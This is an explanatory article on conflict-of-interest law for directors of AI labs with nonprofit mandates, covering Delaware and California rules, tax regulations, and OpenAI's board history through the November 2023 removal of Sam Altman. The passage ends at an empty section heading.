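# Board independence and conflicts of interest at AI labs with nonprofit mandates

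## What conflict-of-interest rules ask of a nonprofit's directors

A conflict of interest arises when a person's private interest could sway a decision they make for an organisation. Corporate and charity law have long dealt with such conflicts by regulating directors. These conflicts matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because two leading developers rely on directors to hold a business to a public purpose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a for-profit company, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its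 board. Both arrangements depend on a few people being willing to forgo revenue for the sake of the public purpose, so it matters what those people own, who employs them and who chose them.

### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's board manages its affairs or directs the people who do, normally acting by a majority vote of the directors present. Most boards leave the daily work to executives, meet a few times a year, and rely heavily on those executives for information. In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's board oversees the managers and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is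 one of its most important tasks. This part of his testimony was standard doctrine, though Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Schizer also told the jury that nonprofit corporations have no owners. A nonprofit may earn a lot of money, but nobody can receive the surplus as a dividend, and nobody holds shares with a right to vote the directors out. A company's shareholders can sue directors they suspect of enriching themselves, but a charity's beneficiaries generally cannot, especially when the beneficiaries are all of humanity.

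State attorneys general sue on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991 after a family fought over its charitable foundation. Delaware's attorney general complained that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that state law gives that official the burden, and that an attorney general who lets a deal pass has in effect ratified it for the beneficiaries. California allows a few more plaintiffs, including a nonprofit's directors, who may sue fellow directors over self-dealing, as Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) wrote in *Turner v. Victoria*. California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it must satisfy both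 states' attorneys general.

### How a nonprofit can control a company

A nonprofit can own a business. The nonprofit Lenfest Institute, for example, owns the Philadelphia Inquirer, a for-profit newspaper, as the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim notes in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. A nonprofit can also control a company without holding most of its shares, by keeping a special class of stock whose holder alone appoints the directors while investors take most of the economic value. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was 26% when Ebrahim wrote, but its "Class N" shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, according to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Ebrahim adds that investors in such a business typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board, because people would see that as a conflict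 of interest.

The company under the nonprofit may be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

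Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can largely decide for themselves how to strike the balance, as a Delaware court confirmed in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders. The terms let the lenders convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, which would have raised their holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued and lost. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that a PBC's directors need not seek the best price when control changes hands, and that their decision stands if it was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors who made the decision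 were disinterested. The case might otherwise have gone differently, because this protection applies only to directors with no stake in the outcome.

The public cannot enforce the duty of a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) directors to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, the directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to receive that benefit, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the stock may sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock.

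A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission. The rules that require directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' returns against other interests do not apply to nonprofit directors. Someone who sits on both boards must therefore weigh stockholders' returns when making decisions for the PBC and disregard them when making decisions for the nonprofit.

### Why a stake means something different here

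Shareholders of an ordinary company usually like directors to own stock, because the directors then gain and lose with them. The Delaware Supreme Court has said that a director's shares in his or her own corporation create no conflict unless the director arranges to favour those shares over everyone else's. Section 365 extends that rule to public benefit corporations (PBCs).

Owning stock in the operating company can give a nonprofit's directors a conflict of interest. Suppose they must decide whether to hold back a new AI model for three months of extra safety testing, at a cost of $1 billion in sales. Directors who own stock would bear part of that loss themselves, while everybody would share the benefit of the testing. This is why, in 2019, OpenAI limited how many of its directors could hold a financial stake.

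A director with a large stake in the company also has a financial reason to fear accidents, because an accident would lower the share price. But the director can lose no more than the shares are worth, while the harm to outsiders from a dangerous system has no such limit. A stockholder's fear of accidents will therefore tend to be weaker than the mission requires, especially for the very large accidents that such a mission is mostly about.

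Directors' stakes in other companies can create different incentives. A director who owns part of a supplier, such as a chipmaker or electricity company, gains when the lab spends more and buys from that firm. One who owns part of a customer has a reason to favour low prices or early access for that customer. One who owns part of a rival can gain from voting to slow the lab down. Such a vote may look prudent, and may even be right, but the other directors would still want to know about the shares.

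Delaware's definition of a "material relationship" covers ties that involve no investment, including family, professional and employment ties, with a catch-all for others. A gift can also be enough. The law firm Morris James, writing on *Cummings v. Eden, C.A. 13007-VCS (February 20, 2018)* (2018), notes that the court considered when a donation to a director's favourite charity compromises the director's independence from the donor. A post in a government that buys from the lab or regulates it would fit the catch-all. The statutory test does not cover a director's conviction that AI companies should move much more slowly, or much faster, because a conviction is not a relationship with someone who profits from the vote. It would be strange to cover such views, since a nonprofit recruits directors partly for their convictions about its purpose.

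### The duty of loyalty and section 144

The detailed rules are based on the duty of loyalty. According to the State of Delaware's plain-language account, this duty forbids directors from putting any personal motive above the corporation's best interests. Violations include unfair self-dealing, acting to hold on to a board seat, and profiting from confidential information. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Oberly* that the people who control a charity also have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets. Profiting from inside knowledge is disloyal even when the charity loses nothing. For example, a director would breach the duty of loyalty by buying a chipmaker's shares after hearing of the lab's purchasing plans.

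Judges will not second-guess the wisdom of a proper decision by a charity's directors, but they examine a decision much more closely when the directors had a stake in it. The usual test then is "entire fairness", which requires the directors to prove that both the price and their own dealings were fair.

In *Oberly*, the attorney general argued that a charity's directors should be held to the law of trusts, under which a trustee may almost never deal with the trust. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that a founder who sets up a charitable corporation has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law, which let a conflicted deal stand if a neutral body approves it.

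Section 144 of the Delaware Code turns that idea into a procedure. The legislature rewrote it in 2025, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the new version on 27 February 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Under this safe harbour, if the board follows the steps, a court will neither undo the deal nor award damages against a director because of the conflict. The directors who vote must know the material facts about the interest and the deal, including any part the conflicted director played in starting or negotiating it. A majority of the disinterested directors must then approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, the decision goes to a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A deal is also protected if disinterested stockholders approve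 it in an informed vote or if it is proved fair, but Section 114 removes the stockholder vote for nonprofits.

A director is disinterested for this purpose if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it and have no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. The definition sets no dollar threshold, so two directors with identical holdings might be classified differently if one has little other wealth and the other is a billionaire.

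The safe harbour leaves in place the core duties that judges have developed, as the law firm Skadden's *Delaware Amendments Provide Safe Harbors* (2025) notes. It also does not protect a deal that breaks the corporation's own charter or an agreement with a government authority. The conditions OpenAI accepted in October 2025 seem to count as such an agreement.

A larger limitation is that section 144 deals with acts and transactions between the corporation and a director, or a business in which a director has an interest. A purchase from a director's company is clearly covered. A decision to release a model early, or to shrink a safety team, has no director or director's company on the other side, so on the most natural reading it falls outside the procedure. The tax and self-dealing rules below are limited in the same way. For the decisions people worry about most at an AI lab, that leaves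 the general duty of loyalty, which is broad and hard to enforce.

### Tax law, California law and the stock exchanges

Federal tax law applies to a charity wherever it incorporates. To keep its exemption, a charity must serve public rather than private interests. A separate rule covers "excess benefit transactions", in which an insider (a "disqualified person") gets more from the charity than they give in return. The insider must repay the excess and pay a tax on it.

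A board can protect itself in advance by establishing what lawyers call a rebuttable presumption that a deal's price is fair. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lays out three steps. People with no conflict must approve the deal beforehand. They must obtain and rely on comparable data, such as independent appraisals or competing bids. And they must write down the basis for the decision as they make it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can then overturn the presumption only with enough contrary evidence to undercut the data. Skipping the steps does not make a deal improper, but the IRS then looks at all the facts and circumstances, as its *Rebuttable presumption* explains.

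The regulation is unusually specific about who has a conflict. It disqualifies the insider who benefits, the insider's family, and anyone who works under the insider or whose pay the insider approves. It also disqualifies directors who have a material financial interest of their own or who trade favours by approving each other's deals.

People often cite two California rules against OpenAI-style boards. One, section 5227 of the California Corporations Code, allows "interested persons" to fill no more than 49% of a nonprofit's board. The term covers only people whom the nonprofit itself has paid for services in the past twelve months, plus their close relatives. It does not cover a director because they have $1 billion invested in the nonprofit's largest supplier. Read literally, it also excludes a director who draws a salary only from the nonprofit's for-profit subsidiary.

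Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code (2009), the self-dealing rule, is stricter and covers any transaction of the nonprofit in which a director has a material financial interest. The nonprofit must have entered the transaction for its own benefit and on fair terms. A majority of all directors in office must have approved it knowing the facts, without counting the interested director's vote. Either the board must also have concluded, after reasonable investigation, that it could not get a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or that must in fact have been true. Approval by the attorney general or a court can replace these requirements. If the transaction meets neither standard, a judge can make the director hand over the profits, and the attorney general has ten years to sue.

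People who cite these rules overstate how clearly either one binds a Delaware nonprofit that operates in California. The California Code's general nonprofit provisions apply to corporations organised under the state's nonprofit laws, and to others that a specific provision brings in. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, Delaware law governs the directors' duties of loyalty and care, while the power to supervise rests on California law. Most likely, sections 5227 and 5233 do not bind such a nonprofit directly, but California's attorney general can still demand comparable protections as a condition of not objecting to a deal. No court ruling settles the question for OpenAI.

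Under stock exchange rules, a director is *independent* if he or she has no employment or other close tie to the company that would compromise judgment in general. This differs from being *disinterested*, which means having no stake in the particular decision being made. The exchange rules apply to companies with listed stock. A nonprofit can never be one, but a company it controls can. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts presume the director disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

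The tests can easily give different results for the same person. The invented directors below sit on the board of a nonprofit that is about to sign a contract with a chip supplier.

| Director | Independent of the organisation? | Disinterested in the supplier contract? | Counts towards California's 49%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired executive who owns 2% of the supplier | Probably | No | No |
| The nonprofit's salaried president, with no tie to the supplier | No | Yes | Yes |
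| Professor whose institute lives on gifts from the supplier's founder | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Sister of a junior engineer on the nonprofit's payroll | Probably | Yes | Yes |

### One contract, step by step

The retired executive in the first row, here called Baird, owns 2% of a supplier worth $5 billion, so her stake is worth $100 million. The nonprofit's board is considering a $2 billion order for the supplier's chips. Approving it would raise the supplier's value by 10%, to $5.5 billion, and Baird's stake by $10 million, to $110 million.

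She also gains if the nonprofit pays too much. Each $100 million of overpayment that reaches the supplier as profit is worth about $2 million to her. If the buyer were an ordinary company, she might also own 2% of it, and her loss on those shares would offset her gain. Nobody can own shares in a nonprofit, so she has no such loss.

Baird discloses to the whole board what she owns, what it is worth and how the contract would affect it. If she introduced the supplier to the chief executive or commented on a draft of the terms, section 144 requires her to disclose that too.

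Recusal means that Baird stays out of the negotiation, the discussion and the vote. Delaware law doesn't require this. She could stay in the room, count towards the quorum and even vote, and the contract would still be safe if enough disinterested directors approved it with full knowledge. Under the stricter federal tax regulation, a conflicted member may meet with the others only to answer questions, and must be absent for the debate and the vote. That regulation probably does not govern this contract, since tax law treats a company as an insider only when insiders own more than 35% of it. A careful board would follow it anyway, because leaving the room is easy.

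The remaining directors ask for competing bids. Suppose one rival offers equivalent chips for $100 million less than Baird's supplier, at $1.9 billion, but would deliver them six months later, and another wants $2.3 billion. The directors then have to decide whether getting the chips six months sooner is worth $100 million. At a lab whose mission includes safety, that depends partly on how fast the lab should move, and the directors should get an answer from someone who does not own the supplier's stock.

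Seven of the board's eight members are disinterested. Four of those seven votes satisfy Delaware's section 144. California's self-dealing rule, where it applies, requires a majority of all eight directors in office without counting Baird's vote, so five of the seven must approve. A contract that passes by four to three is therefore protected under Delaware's rule but open to challenge under California's.

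The minutes should show the terms and the date, who was present for the debate, who voted, which bids the board relied on and how it got them, and what Baird did. The tax regulation requires them to be prepared by the later of the board's next meeting or 60 days after the final action. If the board pays more than the comparable offers suggest, it must also write down why.

Even if Baird and her colleagues do all of this properly, the supplier may have reached the shortlist because of her, or the engineers may have written the specification around its chips before any director saw it. The other directors learn about her part in this from her disclosure, but they still have no bids from the suppliers nobody invited. The MPower rescue had a somewhat similar problem. The lenders' representatives on the board recused themselves, and a special committee of three independent directors hired advisers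 and looked for alternatives. But according to Cooley's account, the board had approved the lenders' term sheet before it appointed the committee, so the committee already had one proposal when it began its search.

It is harder to see whether colleagues are deferring to Baird. The seven who stay behind know her, may like her, and will want her vote on something else next month. Even if she helped recruit some of them, that is not by itself evidence of a conflict under section 144.

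A director who sits on both sides of a deal does not cure the conflict on one board by staying out of the other board's vote. In *Oberly*, the Kirby family's foundation exchanged its stock in a company called Alleghany with the company itself, and two of the foundation's directors sat on both boards. They stayed away when Alleghany's board approved the deal, then voted for it as directors of the foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court called their absence legally irrelevant to the foundation's side of the deal. In any case, all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock, so no disinterested director remained to approve the deal, and only a court could judge whether the price was fair. The trial judge found that it was.

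The contract can also create a conflict well after the purchase. A year later, the board may have to decide whether to pause a training run after a worrying test result. A pause would leave thousands of the supplier's chips idle and put the next order in doubt, so Baird's shares would be as relevant to this decision as they were to the purchase. But the item will be on the agenda as a safety matter, and unless she or somebody else notices the connection, she will be present when the board discusses it.

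## OpenAI's 2019 limit on directors with a financial stake

Delaware's rules apply to the directors of any corporation, but in March 2019 OpenAI added its own limit on directors with a financial stake. Its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and could not raise it as a pure nonprofit. They set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board, and moved most of the staff into it. Investors and employees could hold stakes in this partnership with capped returns, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated the same day. Because even a capped stake could make its owner very rich, it mattered which directors had one.

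OpenAI (2019) described the rule in *OpenAI LP*, the announcement of its new structure. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with the interests of the limited partners, meaning the investors and employees. The board had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes, and the other five or more would decide, for example, whether to make payouts to investors.

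### What the rule covered and what it left out

The voting rule was broader in one respect than section 144 of the Delaware Code, because it was not limited to transactions. It could therefore cover the early release of a model, where investors' interests could well conflict with the mission. But OpenAI gave payouts as the only example in its post and did not say who would judge whether a decision qualified. If nobody raised the conflict when a release came up, directors with stakes would presumably vote as usual. The post also did not require them to leave the room.

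The larger gap was that the rule covered only stakes in the partnership. Under this rule, a director could own a supplier, run a corporate customer, invest in a rival or be married to a rival's founder and still vote on everything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took no equity at first, to keep a majority of the board independent of the company, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023). He could therefore vote on payouts as a director, although he ran the business that the board was overseeing. Altman said in June 2023 that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, such as having an impact and an interesting life. His mentor Paul Graham had suggested another motive to the New York Times, saying that Altman "likes power."

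Indirect interests were harder to classify. Altman described his only financial interest as an "immaterial" one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor in OpenAI LP. The post mentioned both of Hoffman's roles without explaining whether the foundation's stake counted as his. This could have mattered because Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, were employees as well as directors, and employees could hold stakes. If both held one and the foundation's counted too, the board already had the maximum of three directors with stakes. A stake for Altman would have made it four out of eight, which is not a minority.

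### The board from 2019 to mid-2023

OpenAI did not announce every change to its board, so most of the dates below come from Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the membership from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. One date needs a correction, as Shivon Zilis joined the board in 2020. OpenAI's 2019 post, as it now stands, lists her as a director, but TechCrunch's report of the same day and the nonprofit's 2019 tax filing both have Sue Yoon in that seat. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Brockman valued his stake at nearly $30 billion at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

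| Director | On the board | Stake in OpenAI | Other known interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | From 2015 | "Immaterial", through Y Combinator | Chief executive; interest in Helion, a proposed energy supplier |
| Greg Brockman | From 2017 or earlier | Yes | OpenAI executive; interest in Helion |
| Ilya Sutskever | From 2017 or earlier | Eligible as an employee | Chief scientist |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to autumn 2021 | None reported | Founder of Open Philanthropy, a $30 million donor to OpenAI; wife co-founded Anthropic |
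| Reid Hoffman | 2018 to early 2023 | Through his foundation | Partner at the investment firm Greylock; Microsoft director; co-founder of Inflection AI |
| Adam D'Angelo | From April 2018 | None reported | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 to November 2019 | None reported | Led robotics projects at Google at around this time |
| Tasha McCauley | From 2018 | None reported | Adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI |
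| Shivon Zilis | 2020 to March 2023 | None reported | Worked for Musk; mother of his children |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 to July 2023 | None reported | Presidential candidate in 2023 |
| Helen Toner | From September 2021 | None reported | Georgetown University researcher; adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI |

Most of the serious conflicts are in the last column, which the rule did not cover. OpenAI's leaders knew about such conflicts before they wrote the rule. When Musk, a co-founder and the biggest early donor, left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said he had a conflict because his car company, Tesla, was taking more interest in AI, according to Fortune (2019). His failed attempt to get control of OpenAI also contributed to his departure. Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, although the 2019 rule would have let him stay.

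Loeber also objects to McCauley and Toner, who both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. He thinks this made their votes too predictable, and he sees a hint of a corporate conflict in Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic. This seems a much weaker case than Karnofsky's, because a shared outlook is not a conflict of interest, and advising a research group that shares a funder with other people's projects is very different from having a stake in a competitor.

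### Reid Hoffman's departure

Hoffman announced in March 2023 that he was leaving the board. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Greylock was funding start-ups that paid to use OpenAI's models, such as Tome, which makes presentation software. Other customers might suspect that a start-up backed by an OpenAI director was getting better prices or earlier access. Hoffman worried that his seat could "look like it's leading to differential economic advancement" (NECN). He added that OpenAI's board had been careful to avoid conflicts up to then.

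The more direct problem was Inflection AI, which Hoffman had co-founded in 2022 and which was building language models and a chatbot, Pi, in competition with OpenAI. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gives a less amicable account of his departure, based on unnamed sources. They said Altman had asked Hoffman to go and was adamant about it, and that Hoffman was unhappy. Hoffman had played down his part in Inflection, telling people the company existed largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. The sources' account doesn't contradict Hoffman's stated reason, because he could have had a real conflict and still have left only because Altman insisted.

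The same article argued that OpenAI would have done better to keep Hoffman. It said that few people had more experience running technology companies, and that he had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage a rival because Inflection's failure would barely have affected his wealth or reputation. The financial argument is reasonable, and Delaware's test of whether an interest is material works similarly. But Hoffman would have kept hearing about OpenAI's unreleased models while advising a company that was racing to match them, and that knowledge could have affected his advice even if he had no bad motive.

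Hoffman also sat on the board of Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI by mid-2023. He did not publicly give this as a reason for leaving OpenAI's board, although a Microsoft director who owns Microsoft shares has an indirect interest in the partnership.

### Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk

Zilis, a venture capitalist, had no reported stake in OpenAI, but her relationship with Musk was a conflict of interest. Most of what is known about the relationship comes from her testimony on 6 May 2026 and from messages that lawyers showed the jury. She was not a neutral witness. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness* that she had joined Musk's suit as a plaintiff before dropping out at her own request.

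Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016, unpaid, for about ten hours a week. She had turned down the job of chief operating officer. She met Musk there, and from 2017 she also worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In the summer of 2017, the founders were arguing about how to raise money and who would control a for-profit company. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports that Zilis often told Musk and his aide Sam Teller what the others had told her. The other founders knew she was a go-between and made use of it. She told the court, "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes."

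Zilis did not tell OpenAI everything she knew about Musk's plans. *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) reports that she wrote on 20 August 2017 that Musk's $5 million for OpenAI that quarter was on hold, and that Musk did not tell Brockman and Sutskever until 1 September. Musk also seems to have suggested putting Zilis, Teller and his money manager, Jared Birchall, on OpenAI's board so that he would control it. Zilis wrote to Teller that she had not shared this with OpenAI.

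After Musk left the board in 2018, Shivon Zilis asked him by text whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or start to pull away. He told her to stay close, and said he would try to recruit several of OpenAI's staff to Tesla. The exchange is the clearest evidence that she meant to keep Musk informed, and it took place about two years before she became a director.

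Altman then invited her onto the board. The founders may not have seen that text, but they knew who she worked for. "She was proxy Elon in some ways," Brockman testified, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*.

In 2021, while she was a director, Zilis gave birth to twins conceived by IVF with Musk's sperm. Newswav reports that the two had agreed to keep his paternity secret because of security concerns around him. Zilis told Brockman about the children but not who the father was. In July 2022, a Business Insider reporter warned her that the outlet was about to publish that Musk was the father, and she called Altman. Brockman testified that he found out from the news.

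Her wish for privacy is understandable, but a disclosure rule exists to keep a director from deciding for the rest of the board whether her own tie matters. She made that decision for them, so for at least six months the other directors could not consider the question.

Several directors then wanted her off the board, according to Brockman. He and Sutskever argued for keeping her because she helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI, and the board voted to let her stay. She had told Brockman that the relationship was "entirely platonic". That should have made little difference, since two people who have children together have a family tie even if they aren't a couple. The reason for keeping her was also awkward, because the closeness to Musk that made her useful to OpenAI also gave her the conflict. Brockman said he trusted her to handle the conflict.

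Whether she passed information to Musk while she was a director is disputed. She answered "Certainly not" when asked whether that had been part of her job (California Insider, 2026), and she testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him during those years. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that her relationship had put her in a position to give Musk information, "which she did". Lopatto, who watched her testify, did not believe her denials. But the strongest messages are from 2017 and 2018, so they show how she saw her role then and do not establish what she did after 2020.

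Zilis's vote on Microsoft is some evidence that she was not acting on Musk's orders. In 2023 she voted to approve a deal in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In his lawsuit, Musk treats the same deal as the moment when the other founders "stole the charity", though he may have objected to it only after the vote. Zilis testified that her view of OpenAI changed after Musk criticised the investment and after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped to restore Altman to his job in November 2023. She said she had already doubted Altman's candour while she was a director, partly over a proposed deal with Helion.

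She resigned in March 2023, as Musk was starting the rival company that became xAI. "When the father of your babies starts a competitive effort", she had texted a friend in February, "there is nothing to be done". OpenAI alleges that she knew about the rival before the public did. In her deposition she said that Altman had phoned to say he had heard about it, and that she had told him it was time to resign if it was true. By the trial she no longer remembered the call. Her text to the friend said she was resigning because Musk's effort had "become well known", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that she already knew about it.

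When a lawyer asked Shivon Zilis whether her loyalties had been divided, she replied that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). This is close to the wording of OpenAI's mission, and she may well have meant it. But sincere belief in the mission was not enough to meet her duty of loyalty, which also required her to keep the nonprofit's confidences and tell her colleagues about her conflicts.

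### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer website. In February 2023 Quora launched Poe, a service that lets people use chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. This made Quora both a customer of OpenAI and a competitor to ChatGPT. Poe's costs would fall if OpenAI cut the price it charged developers, and Poe might lose subscribers if OpenAI gave ChatGPT a popular new feature. Either decision could come before the board.

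Brockman testified that he had favoured removing D'Angelo, or at least having him recuse himself from some matters. Altman publicly defended D'Angelo in late November 2023, when D'Angelo was the only director left from the old board. According to *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023), Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself "when appropriate" and had offered to leave. Altman had little reason to flatter a man who had just helped to fire him, although he now had to work with him. He did not say which decisions D'Angelo had recused himself from, so it is hard to tell how much the recusals achieved.

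Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started work on Poe, and pointed out that Hoffman had left over less direct conflicts. It is hard to find a principle that explains why Hoffman left but D'Angelo stayed. Both had ties to OpenAI's customers and to a competing chatbot, and D'Angelo was running his company full-time. D'Angelo was still a director in May 2026.

Meyer asked several governance experts about directors of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet who had interests in AI start-ups. Nell Minow, of the advisory firm ValueEdge, doubted that recusal could work, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy." Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School said disclosure and recusal were the usual practice, but noted the objection that the director still learns both companies' secrets. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, said companies often want such directors for their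 knowledge of the industry. Minow's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI than to Microsoft, because OpenAI had no other line of business for a conflicted director to oversee.

### Whether the rule was adequate

OpenAI presented the limit on stakes as one of several protections. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Caps on returns limited what anyone could gain, and the nonprofit kept control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, cites Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that the governance safeguards were important to the mission. Hoffman and Altman both said the board watched for conflicts the rule didn't cover and dealt with them as they came up.

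Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked the reassurance that only some directors would be allowed a financial interest. Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that profit caps often fail when the owners have strategic aims or can benefit indirectly. The same reasoning applies to a limit on directors' stakes. Hoffman could gain from OpenAI's decisions without a share of its profits, because Greylock's companies were buying its products.

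The rule was meant to stop directors from voting to enrich themselves as investors, and it was a sensible way to do that. In the disputes over Hoffman, Zilis and D'Angelo, nobody seems to have accused them of that. The board had to use its judgment in those cases, and it did so unevenly. It let Zilis stay after a vote and D'Angelo stay with recusals, while Hoffman, according to Semafor, left because the chief executive wanted him to.

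### From nine directors to six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Hoffman and Zilis left by March, and Hurd, a Republican politician, left in July to concentrate on his presidential campaign. His departure was prudent because a charity may not take part in election campaigns, but it was unrelated to any conflict over OpenAI's business. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner remained.

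Conflicts of interest therefore explain two of the three departures, and the 2019 rule explains none. The board had added members around the time of earlier departures. D'Angelo joined two months after Musk left, and Toner joined at about the time Karnofsky resigned. In 2023, however, nobody filled the empty seats. Semafor reported that Altman had been trying to add directors, and a reader's comment on Loeber's timeline cites newspaper reports that the board was deadlocked over candidates. That deadlock probably did more to keep the board small than any concern about conflicts.

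The 2019 limit also became tighter as the board shrank. In June 2023, when the board had seven members, Altman joked that he might take a single share so that people would stop asking why he had none. If Brockman and Sutskever both held stakes, Altman's share would have meant that three of the seven directors had one, which the rule allowed. Hurd left three weeks later, after which three directors with stakes would have been half the board and broken the rule.

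## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of its six directors voted for this: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The following Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

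Departures from the board earlier that year had made the vote possible. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The board's reduction from nine directors to six lowered the votes he needed at a full meeting from five to four, but all four directors other than Altman and Brockman had to agree.

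### How the four came to agree

Sutskever discussed Altman's management with Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, the three directors who did not work for OpenAI. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had supporting screenshots, and Sutskever replied with a 52-page memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He believed the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the directors a memo criticising Brockman.

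Much of the information in the Altman memo was second-hand. One passage gave a reason for Altman's departure from Y Combinator. Sutskever got it from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so. When asked why he had not approached several of the people it named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. By 2025 he had come to think that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

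The directors had information beyond the memo. Toner testified that senior executives had expressed "serious concerns" about Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. She and McCauley had also dealt with him as directors for years. Still, the four acted quickly and told almost nobody. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A summary of *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* dates the vote to 16 November. Altman learned of it on a video call the next day, and Murati became interim chief executive.

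### What the directors owned

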